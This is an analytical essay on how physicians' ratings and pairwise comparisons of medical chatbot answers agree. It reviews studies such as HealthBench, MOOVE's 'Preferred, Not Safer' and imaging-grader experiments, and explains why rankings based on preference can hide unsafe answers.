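| Ibuprofen: blunt, with warning | 3 | +1, 0 | 4 | −1, 0 | 2 |
| Hopelessness: crisis line first | 3 | +1, +1 | 5 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| Hopelessness: questions first | 3 | +1, −1 | 3 | −1, +1 | 3 |

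The two doctors' ratings of the ibuprofen answers differ widely. Doctor 1 scores the answer without the warning higher than Doctor 2 scores the answer with it. But each doctor scores the blunt answer one point above the friendly one, so both would choose the blunt answer.

The doctors would choose differently between the answers about hopelessness. Doctor 1 thinks immediate danger comes first and prefers the answer that gives a crisis line by two points. Doctor 2 worries that someone who gets a phone number straight away will close the chat, and prefers the answer that asks questions by two points. The ratings partly hid this disagreement because both doctors gave the second answer a 3. Doctor 1 had a low opinion of it but rates leniently, while Doctor 2 had a high opinion of it but rates strictly.

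A doctor may also be strict about only one topic, for example by taking a point off every answer about suicide. That deduction cancels out too, as long as both answers in the pair respond to the same message.

If several doctors have rated the same large set of answers, a statistician can remove a general offset without comparisons by subtracting each doctor's average from that doctor's ratings. Comparisons are worth the extra work only if they do something more, such as cancel strictness about particular topics or help doctors notice small differences.

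### How much agreement comparing can add

The possible gain depends on how much each part of the rating varies. If $V_q$, $V_b$, $V_d$ and $V_e$ are the variances of the four parts, the version of the ICC that counts offsets as disagreement is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_b + V_d + V_e}$$

Once the offset cancels, the correlation between two doctors' score differences is

$$r = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_d + V_e}$$

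If all the parts vary independently and follow normal curves, and the pairs come at random from one set of answers, two doctors will choose the same answer with probability

$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

In each row of the next table, true quality has a variance of 1 and the ICC is 0.33.

| Variance of offsets | Variance of case-specific disagreement and error | ICC of the ratings | Correlation after offsets cancel | Same choice |
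|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 61% |

A researcher who knows only that the ICC is 0.33 therefore can't tell whether doctors comparing answers would agree nearly always or at a rate closer to chance. Physicians who compared chatbot answers for ClinAlign agreed 70% of the time, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59, although their pairs weren't a random sample of medical answers.

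### Eye specialists with different cut-offs

The best evidence for comparing comes from retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of premature babies. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. "Pre-plus" describes vessels that are abnormal, but not enough for plus disease. According to *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026), the diagnosis helps decide whether a baby gets laser treatment or an injection into the eye, and recognizing severe disease late can lead to a detached retina and permanent loss of sight.

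Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, had six experts, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, judge the same 34 images in two ways. When the experts classified the images as normal, pre-plus or plus, they agreed poorly. The average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.63 between pairs of experts. The experts also compared images two at a time and picked the more severe one. The researchers used Elo scores to turn each expert's choices into a ranking. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.84, and the lowest between any two experts was 0.74.

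A companion paper by Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) explains why the two results differ so much. They had eight experts classify images, then ordered the images by average severity. Each expert's classifications followed a consistent pattern, as if that person had a personal cut-off for how abnormal the vessels must be. Suppose ten images run from mildest to most severe, and one expert diagnoses plus disease from the fourth image onward while another starts at the eighth. The two experts would disagree about four of the ten images but still pick the same image as worse in every pair.

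The jump from 0.27 to 0.84 exaggerates what comparing achieved, though, because the two numbers measure different things. Weighted kappa is lower when one expert consistently gives higher ratings than another, but correlation isn't affected by that, so a correlation between the experts' original classifications would also have been higher than their kappa. The ranking from the averaged classifications had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons, so the classifications already contained much of the same information about severity. Each ranking also combined many choices, which lets occasional mistakes average out. With 34 images there are 561 possible pairs, and each image appears in 33 of them. A correlation of 0.84 between rankings doesn't mean that two experts would make the same choice in 84% of single comparisons.

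In a larger follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), 34 experts from the committee that maintains the disease's international classification judged 30 images for plus disease and compared each image with every other. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.67, and the average correlation was 0.88. It's again unclear how much the comparisons contributed to these figures, because the published summary describes both as statistics on the experts' classifications but then reports them for "plus disease image comparison".

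The original study also had five less specialized graders, two of whom weren't physicians, rank a separate set of 100 images. Their rankings and the experts' had an average correlation of 0.97. People apparently don't need years of training to see which vessels are wider and more twisted, although they may need it to decide when a baby needs treatment. Comparing images doesn't settle that decision, because a ranking has no cut-off for treatment.

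### Radiologists who rated and compared the same scans

Another imaging study used the same kind of statistic for both scoring and comparing. Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, asked five radiologists and a radiology resident to judge the image quality of abdominal CT scans. The researchers prepared two sets of 50 scans, one with fairly large differences in quality and one with small differences. Each doctor scored every scan from 1 to 5, and repeatedly chose the better of two scans until a computer could rank all 50 in a set. Each ranking took about 220 comparisons instead of all 1,225 possible ones, because the program relied on the assumption that a doctor who prefers scan A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C.

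Hoeijmakers and colleagues reported the reliability of the six doctors' averaged judgments. A standard formula converts these figures to the reliability of a single doctor's judgments, which matters more when only one or two doctors judge each item.

| Scans | Six doctors averaged: ratings | Six doctors averaged: comparisons | One doctor: ratings | One doctor: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger differences in quality | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
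| Smaller differences in quality | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Some of this improvement is automatic. Every doctor who ranks 50 scans uses each place from 1 to 50 exactly once, so nobody can be more lenient overall than anyone else. The confusion tables for the ratings show that some doctors did score most scans lower than their colleagues.

But comparing also seems to have helped the doctors make finer distinctions. When they judged 25 of the scans again at least two weeks later, two of them gave 64% and 72% of the scans a 4 both times. Another doctor gave nearly every scan a 4, yet ranked the scans distinctly and fairly consistently. That doctor could see differences too small to show up on the five-point scale, and asking which of two scans is better can recover such differences even when both scored a 4. Four of the six doctors agreed substantially more with their own earlier judgments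 when they compared scans than when they scored them. One did about equally well with both methods, and one did worse when comparing.

The comparisons took about three times as long as the ratings, yet single-doctor reliability still reached only 0.38 for the easier set, far below the correlations between rankings of retinal images. So comparing doesn't guarantee strong agreement, even when doctors judge pictures and answer only one question.

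### What three psychiatrists disagreed about

Doctors can plausibly place the width and twisting of blood vessels on one scale from mild to severe. But an answer to someone in distress has to be safe, kind, correct and useful, and doctors may weigh these aims differently, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study seem to have done.

The researchers wrote 90 messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and substance use, varying how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing the 360 answers. The three psychiatrists practiced using the rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

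The ICC was lowest, at 0.09, for boundaries, meaning whether the answer makes the chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when needed. It was highest, at 0.30, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.56. Disagreement was marginally higher on answers that might reinforce hallucinations than on answers about suicide and self-harm, which Jafari and colleagues emphasize. In both categories, scores were typically about 0.60 points from the average of the three psychiatrists, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

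All of these measures count offsets as disagreement, and the offsets were large. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B gave 3.76 and C gave 3.64. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this criterion. In the interviews afterward, C explained that an answer needed to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

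This is a real disagreement about what chatbots should do, but much of it would disappear in a comparison. If neither answer contains the reminder, C takes the same number of points off both.

The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how much disagreement would disappear. On boundaries, the variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.82, while the variance within A's scores is about 0.5 and within C's about 0.2. If B's scores varied as much as A's, the offsets between the psychiatrists' averages would account for roughly two thirds of all the variance on this criterion. Removing these offsets would raise the ICC from 0.09 to about 0.27, and two psychiatrists judging only boundaries would then choose the same answer about 59% of the time.

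Offsets can't explain the disagreement on active listening. The three psychiatrists' averages were within 0.4 points of one another, so comparing would have cancelled little, yet the ICC was only 0.30. Comparing would probably have improved agreement most where it was worst, but still left it low.

### A negative alpha without opposite opinions

Jafari and colleagues also reported Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was −0.20 for boundaries, which they interpreted as structured disagreement worse than chance, with some psychiatrists giving high scores where others gave low ones.

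But alpha can be negative simply because one doctor consistently gives lower scores than another. Suppose one doctor scores four answers 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3. They agree completely about which answers are better. Alpha compares the gap between their scores for the same answer with the gap between two scores picked at random from all eight. The first gap is always two points and the second is usually smaller, so alpha is −0.40.

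The psychiatrists' ICC for boundaries was low but positive, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.12. If they had consistently ranked the answers in opposite orders, the ICC would have been negative. The negative alpha therefore reflects C's strict standard more than opposite preferences.

C wasn't strict on every criterion, either. C gave the highest average scores for the severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. A 5 in Jafari and colleagues' rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger in the answers, although one passage of their paper treats high scores as signs of greater harm and concludes that C saw the most. A single number for each psychiatrist's strictness wouldn't capture this difference between criteria, but comparing two answers would cancel both C's strictness on some criteria and C's leniency on harm, if each applied equally to both answers.

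### Different clinical priorities

The interviews suggest disagreements that comparing answers wouldn't remove. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer might make the person leave and not try again. Expert C paid particular attention to culture and to how little a chatbot knows about the user's life. A and B could easily choose differently between a cautious, impersonal answer and a warm but less careful one, even though each follows a reasonable clinical approach.

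The scores are consistent with this. Answers that B rated highly for empathy nearly always scored highly with B on boundaries too, with a correlation of 0.90. For A, the correlation was 0.40. The psychiatrists may therefore have had different ideas about how the criteria fit together, so they wouldn't necessarily combine them in the same way when choosing an overall winner. (C's correlation was 0.05, but C's nearly constant scores for boundaries would make any correlation hard to see.)

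The psychiatrists also had to imagine the person who had written each message. B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." An answer that reassures one user could delay treatment for another, and a psychiatrist learns nothing more about the user by seeing a second answer.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks rather than measurement error, and they doubt that more training with the rubric would resolve it. The interviews make it plausible that frameworks mattered, but they can't show how much, because the researchers looked for explanations after seeing the scores and interviewed only the same three people. Nobody scored an answer twice, so the study can't distinguish a psychiatrist's settled view from a score that would have been different the next day.

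The study didn't include any comparisons, but the researchers released the scores. Each message has four answers, which makes 540 pairs in total. Anyone could count how often the psychiatrists ranked the two answers in a pair the same way. Many pairs would be ties, especially for C on boundaries, but the count would show how much disagreement remains once offsets are removed.

Martini, Schluessel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, made a similar calculation for ten German geriatricians, who rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 common patient questions. The researchers converted each doctor's ratings into ranks, which removes the offsets, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. W runs from 0 to 1, and ten doctors ranking at random would average about 0.1. The values ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, with a median of 0.53,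 which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between two doctors.

These doctors still agreed only moderately after the researchers removed each doctor's offset. The figure is imprecise because the researchers ranked answers within small groups, some of only three. Most of the answers also got high ratings for accuracy and relevance, which left few clear differences to rank. Each answer responded to a different question, whereas a doctor making a comparison would normally see two answers to the same question.

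### How little offset HealthBench contains

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how strict doctors are in general. Many more physicians rated chatbot answers for HealthBench, marking whether the answers met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these yes-or-no labels from 186 physicians and estimated where the variance comes from.

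| Source | Share of the variance in labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The rater offset is 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8% as case-specific disagreement and error. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the individual answer. Even if every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the 81.8% includes that difference in quality.

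The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate real differences between answers from case-specific disagreement and error. Two physicians gave the same case different labels about 22% of the time. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the variance that physicians don't share is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% is unshared. Subtracting the 2.4% for offsets leaves about 59% for case-specific disagreement and error. Real differences between answers account for about 23%. The correlation between two physicians' labels would be about 0.39, and removing the offsets would raise it only to 0.40.

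Some physicians may be strict about one criterion and lenient about another. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, it accounted for about half of the variance they had attributed to the criteria. A comparison on a single criterion would cancel this kind of strictness too, but the correlation would still be only about 0.44.

These results probably understate how much comparing could improve agreement on ratings that use a longer scale. A physician's leniency has less effect on a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion than on a five-point score for empathy. Comparing could also cancel out a physician's strictness about one patient's situation if it affected both answers equally, but the analysis can't separate that strictness from disagreement about a single answer. Still, the results give no reason to expect the dramatic improvement seen with retinal images.

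Giving doctors missing information, such as whether the person asking about ibuprofen takes other medicines, may increase their agreement more than showing them a second answer. A separate group of physicians had labeled why some of the HealthBench conversations were uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when it contained no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain but nothing was missing, they disagreed on 13.4%. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

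It is also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is error, because no physician labeled the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging several judgments would help if physicians are as inconsistent about chatbot answers, but would only produce a more stable compromise if they hold settled but different views.

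### When doctors compared open-ended answers

In *MedSonor*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) measured agreement on actual comparisons. Their chat model answers medical questions that include recordings such as coughs or heart sounds. Two attending physicians and four residents listened to the recordings and compared two anonymous answers at a time. They could choose either answer, declare a tie or mark the pair as impossible to judge. All six judged the same 18 pairs.

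On average, two physicians gave the same verdict 59.6% of the time (95% interval 46.0% to 73.8%). The two attending physicians agreed on 9 of the 17 pairs (52.9%), and the residents agreed with one another 59.8% of the time. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. All six physicians gave the same verdict on only four pairs.

Because ties counted as a third verdict, chance agreement could be well below 50%. If all three verdicts were equally common, kappa would be about 0.39. If there were almost no ties and each answer won half the time, kappa would be about 0.19. Neither value is high enough to suggest that comparing answers brought these physicians close to consensus.

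The physicians also worked fast. Each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or one every 45 seconds, including time to listen to the recordings, so some of their disagreements may be slips that more time could have prevented. They didn't rate each answer separately on a scale, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed even less that way.

*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test on chat answers. Nine physicians reviewed answers to 50 clinical questions from five systems: three general chatbots, a literature-search tool called OpenEvidence, and ChatRWD, which runs new analyses of patient records. For each question, the physicians judged each answer separately, including whether it was good enough to justify or change their practice, and then picked the best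 of the five.

The doctors agreed slightly less about which answer was best (kappa 0.31) than about whether an answer was good enough to act on (kappa 0.38). The opposite happened with the retinal images, even though offsets (some doctors being consistently stricter than others) could affect only the yes-or-no judgment.

Picking the best answer was probably harder than judging each answer separately, so the lower agreement doesn't show that comparing made agreement worse. The general chatbots rarely produced an answer worth acting on, which made many of the separate judgments easy. None of them won a majority vote for best answer on any question, so picking the best usually meant choosing between ChatRWD and OpenEvidence. Physicians could reasonably differ about whether to trust published studies or a new analysis that fitted the question more closely. Low and colleagues also found much higher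 agreement (alpha 0.79) when they sorted answers into five categories by relevance and evidence, but one category was for cases where the system hadn't produced an answer.

The physicians could also recognize each system by the format of its answers. Many of the researchers worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, the system that won most often. Picking the best of five answers is also a different task from choosing between two.

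A better test would have the same doctors rate answers one at a time and, a few weeks later, choose between pairs of those answers, with some items repeated in both formats. The researchers could infer each doctor's preferences from the ratings, then compare agreement on these implied choices with agreement on the real ones. Offsets can't affect either. If doctors agree more on the real choices, seeing the answers side by side has helped them in some other way, as it seems to have helped the radiologists. If they don't, a hospital could get the same agreement by subtracting one rating from another, and the ratings would still show whether the doctors thought either answer was good enough to send.

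## Checking whether the preferred answer is the safer one

When doctors choose between two answers and also rate each one, researchers can check whether the doctors prefer the safer answer. The largest set of such judgments comes from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a website where clinicians judge chatbot answers to medical questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. The paper expanded on the project's early report, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*.

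If they are right, the problem affects training as well as rankings. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, has already used clinicians' evaluations from its part of the project to align a 70-billion-parameter medical model.

### The case against preference

MOOVE's clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts that match current guidelines). A −2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and a −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out a key constraint. Elhassan and colleagues counted both scores as failures, so a failure rate of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the answers were dangerous.

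They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and compared each model's score with its failure rates.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
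| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| QwenVL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The model clinicians liked best had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, two and a half times that of the model in second place. Llama 3.3, which came second to last, had one of the lowest rates. Elhassan and colleagues also reported that in 46.0% of choices, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. They described these choices as carrying no positive safety signal.

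### When the two ratings differed

That 46.0% combines answers the clinician rated less harmless than the alternative with answers rated equally harmless. Readers can separate the two groups using the paper's figures.

| Criterion | Pairs | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
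| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians chose the answer they rated as more harmful in about 206 of 5,162 pairs. When they rated one answer safer than the other, they chose the safer one about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy was about 97%.

Most of the 46.0% are ties. If a clinician rates two answers as equally harmless, neither is the safer choice, so a tie isn't evidence that preference and safety conflict. A tie also isn't evidence that both answers are safe, because two answers rated −2 tie as well. The clinician's choice between those two can't show that both are dangerous, because it only compares one answer with the other.

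The clinicians' individual preferences closely matched their own safety ratings. The case against preference therefore has to rest on the ranking of the models or on faults in the ratings.

### Preference scores and failure rates

Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. If they used the preference scores, it would mean that clinicians preferred models that failed less often, the opposite of the paper's claim. If they used rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred model, it would mean that clinicians preferred models that failed more often.

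The results for the 12 models in their table support neither version. The correlation between preference scores and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, or about 0.11 if rank numbers replace the scores. The table therefore shows no clear relationship and gives little reason to use the ranking to find a safe model. But 12 models are too few to establish that no relationship exists. The 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, and leaving out GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 would change the correlation to −0.59.

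Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. But in the table, every harmlessness average is positive, and the only negative accuracy average belongs to QwenVL Max, which ranks ninth. In a separate analysis, the researchers found harmlessness failures in 22.0% of answers to short cases and 36.9% of answers to long ones. No model in the table has a failure rate above 18.0%, so the two analyses can't be based on the same set of ratings.

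A larger problem is that the models answered different cases. Clinicians chose between two answers to the same case, but a model's failure rate averages over whichever cases it received, and some were much harder than others. Clinicians found harmlessness failures in 0.3% of answers in endocrinology and 31.2% in pathology.

Suppose two equally safe models fail on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If 10% of one model's cases are hard and 50% of the other's are, their failure rates will be 7.5% and 17.5%, nearly the same gap as between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS.

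The hardest cases involved electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), where 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. These cases may explain the high failure rates of models that can read images, such as GPT-4o, but they can't explain the gap between the two most preferred models, because neither was tested on images. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading their table as a direct comparison of the models' safety. GPT-OSS may be less safe, or it may have received harder written cases. The researchers could find out by comparing failure rates on cases that both models answered.

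The difference in preference between these two models is also tiny. GPT-OSS leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.09, which means clinicians would be expected to choose it about 52% of the time, and the intervals around the two scores overlap.

### Choices and ratings from the same clinician

The 93% figure has its own serious weakness, because the same clinician made the choice and gave both ratings. A good first impression may have influenced all three, as it could have in the Med-PaLM 2 study. A doctor who overlooks the warfarin will prefer the friendly answer about ibuprofen and also rate it as harmless. The figure therefore shows that clinicians' choices matched their own ratings, but it may greatly overstate how often they picked the answer that was actually safer. It also covers only about a fifth of the choices, because both answers needed full ratings.

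Medical experts sometimes overlook errors when they judge alone. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. To look for the same problem in MedExpert, an existing dataset, the researchers asked medical experts to review 124 sections of answers on which an AI judge disagreed with the original label. One missed error, about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, was probably harmless. Another, about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the procedure, could lead someone to ignore a warning sign. Because the researchers picked sections where they expected mistakes, the review doesn't show how often a single expert misses one.

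A wrong answer can also persuade a doctor who knew the right one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51.0% to 78.4%). A doctor who adopts a wrong answer would presumably also rate it as accurate.

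Another clinician might have rated MOOVE's answers differently, too. Elhassan and colleagues found only moderate agreement about harmlessness, and less about accuracy.

### Is completeness a surface feature?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to work out what drove the choices. They predicted each choice from the differences between the two answers, first using only the ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, then only what they called surface features: length, clarity and completeness. They measured how well each method predicted the choices with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a method that always gives each answer a 50% chance and 1 for a method that always predicts the choice made with certainty.

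A pseudo-R² of $R^2$ means that the formula gave an average probability (geometric mean) of $0.5^{1-R^2}$ to the answer the clinician chose.

| Information used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or escalation to further care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

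The researchers summarized this as surface features explaining 51.6% of preference and safety explaining 48.3%. But the two groups overlap heavily. Their individual pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, above the maximum of 1, and together the groups reach only 0.731. Roughly 0.41 of that could come from either group. Surface features add about 0.18 to what the safety ratings predict, and safety ratings add about 0.14 to what surface features predict. This calculation is rough because pseudo-R² values don't divide up exactly, but it gives little reason to think that clinicians cared more about presentation than about safety.

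Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they could do, and the researchers checked which of these each system recommended. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases involved a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

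The program that checked the answers sometimes counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so the share of omissions may be somewhat too high. Even so, a doctor who prefers the more complete answer may do so because it is safer, since omissions can make an answer dangerous, as they do in the friendly answer about ibuprofen.

Length is a more suspect reason to prefer an answer. MOOVE's clinicians usually chose the longer answer, although length had no significant effect on MedArena once researchers accounted for other features of style. Elhassan and colleagues also split the answers by length and found that the models clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate among shorter answers (correlation 0.62) but not among longer ones (0.01). Harmlessness failures were more than twice as common among the longer answers (49.7% against 22.6%). Long answers may make errors harder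 to notice, or models may have written more about the difficult cases.

### How good choices can hide dangerous answers

A ranking can hide dangerous answers even if clinicians notice every one. Suppose they compare models X and Y on 1,000 questions. On 980 questions, both answers are safe, and clinicians prefer X 60% of the time because its writing is clearer. On the other 20, X gives dangerous advice and Y doesn't, and clinicians choose Y every time. X still ranks higher because it wins 588 of the 1,000 comparisons.

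| Questions | Comparisons | X's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers safe | 980 | 588 |
| Only X's answer dangerous | 20 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 588 (58.8%) |

Whenever one answer was safer, the clinicians picked it. X still won overall by about 62 Elo points. If X had never given a dangerous answer, it would have won about 60% of the comparisons. Its 20 dangerous answers lowered its win rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 votes. X would stay ahead until about one in six of its answers was dangerous.

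This happens because every vote has the same weight, whether the clinician rejected an answer as unclear or as dangerous. A hospital that chose X for its higher rank would get 20 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions, whereas Y would give none.

Elhassan and colleagues' advice to report failure rates separately is sound even if clinicians' individual choices are excellent. Their figures also show that averages across all of medicine can hide problems in one specialty. In pathology, 38.2% of answers failed on either criterion, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health, so a model that looks acceptable overall could still be a poor choice for a pathology department.

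### The adjusted ranking

Elhassan and colleagues also proposed a way to build safety into the ranking. If a clinician preferred answer A but rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers counted the vote as a win for B, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some that were persuasive but clinically weaker moved down. The researchers say the result depends on which cases each model received and is not a definitive safety ranking.

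The rule would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes that came with ratings. Clinicians rated the chosen answer lower for harmlessness in 4.0% of pairs and for accuracy in 2.1%, and the total depends on how many pairs are in both groups. This could easily reorder models with similar scores, such as the top two, but a model would move far only if most of the reversals affected it.

In the example of X and Y, the adjustment would leave X in first place. The clinicians already chose Y on all 20 questions where X gave a dangerous answer, so there are no votes to reverse on those questions. The rule corrects votes that contradict the clinician's own ratings, but it still gives every vote the same weight.

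The rule also treats all contradictions alike. It reverses a vote for an answer rated +1 over one rated +2, even though both are good, just as it reverses a vote for a −2 over a +2. It does not change ties, including ties between two dangerous answers.

When harmlessness and accuracy favor different answers, the rule reverses the clinician's vote whichever answer they choose. Suppose a clinician rates A as more harmless and B as more accurate. The rule reverses a vote for A because B is more accurate, and a vote for B because A is more harmless. The ranking therefore records the opposite of what the clinician decided after weighing both criteria. A developer could avoid this by reversing a vote only when the chosen answer is a failure and the other isn't.

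### When doctors look for errors separately

A stronger test asks experts to look for errors separately from choosing the answer they prefer. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), 16 radiologists judged chest X-ray reports from the United States and India. In one task, they chose between a report by an AI model and the original report by a radiologist, or declared them equally good. In another, they marked any errors in a single report. They did not know who had written the reports in either task. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could harm the patient or change a decision such as how to treat them.

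| Reports | AI report preferred or judged equal | Significant errors per AI report, abnormal X-rays | Significant errors per radiologist's report, abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| India | 60% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Experts preferred the AI model's reports more often in the set where it also made fewer errors. This could be a coincidence, since there were only two sets of reports. The preferences also cover both normal and abnormal X-rays.

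The researchers' next experiment is more informative because it changed the errors directly. They replaced the passages that radiologists had marked as wrong with those radiologists' corrections, then had others compare the corrected reports with the originals. Fixing the errors made the reports more popular. The share of AI reports that at least one of two radiologists considered as good as the original or better rose from 54% to 66% in the American set and from 63% to 80% in the Indian one.

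Corrected reports still often lost comparisons. The researchers thought this was partly because radiologists disagreed with each other, but they also noticed that some edits made the reports read unnaturally. In one, a radiologist had replaced a whole sentence with "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A rater could prefer the smoother report even when the other was clinically more correct.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) studied questions much closer to the one about warfarin. Health professionals had sent these 70 questions to a hospital's drug information center in Hannover, and more than half concerned drugs whose effects can combine dangerously, as those of warfarin and ibuprofen do. Three physicians, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, compared the center's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5. The physicians preferred the center's answers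 in 97–100% of cases, and each found false information more often in ChatGPT's.

The evaluators also judged the preferred source to be the more accurate one. But ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, and its answers were so much worse that even the least experienced evaluator chose against it almost every time. The evaluators agreed much more closely about which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94) than about whether an answer contained false information (0.49), so they could make the same choice without noticing the same errors. They still preferred the source they judged more accurate when the other was much worse overall. If both answers had been polished and only one had contained a dangerous mistake, the choice might have depended on which physician was reading.

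### From doctors' approval to patients' health

Even a careful reviewer usually sees only text. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used better-informed judges in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, which compared care plans written with and without an AI model's feedback at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which had received feedback. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions, and academic physicians separately reviewed some of the written notes. To test preferences similarly, researchers could have one group of doctors choose between two answers and another group, who have examined the patient, judge what would happen if someone followed each one.

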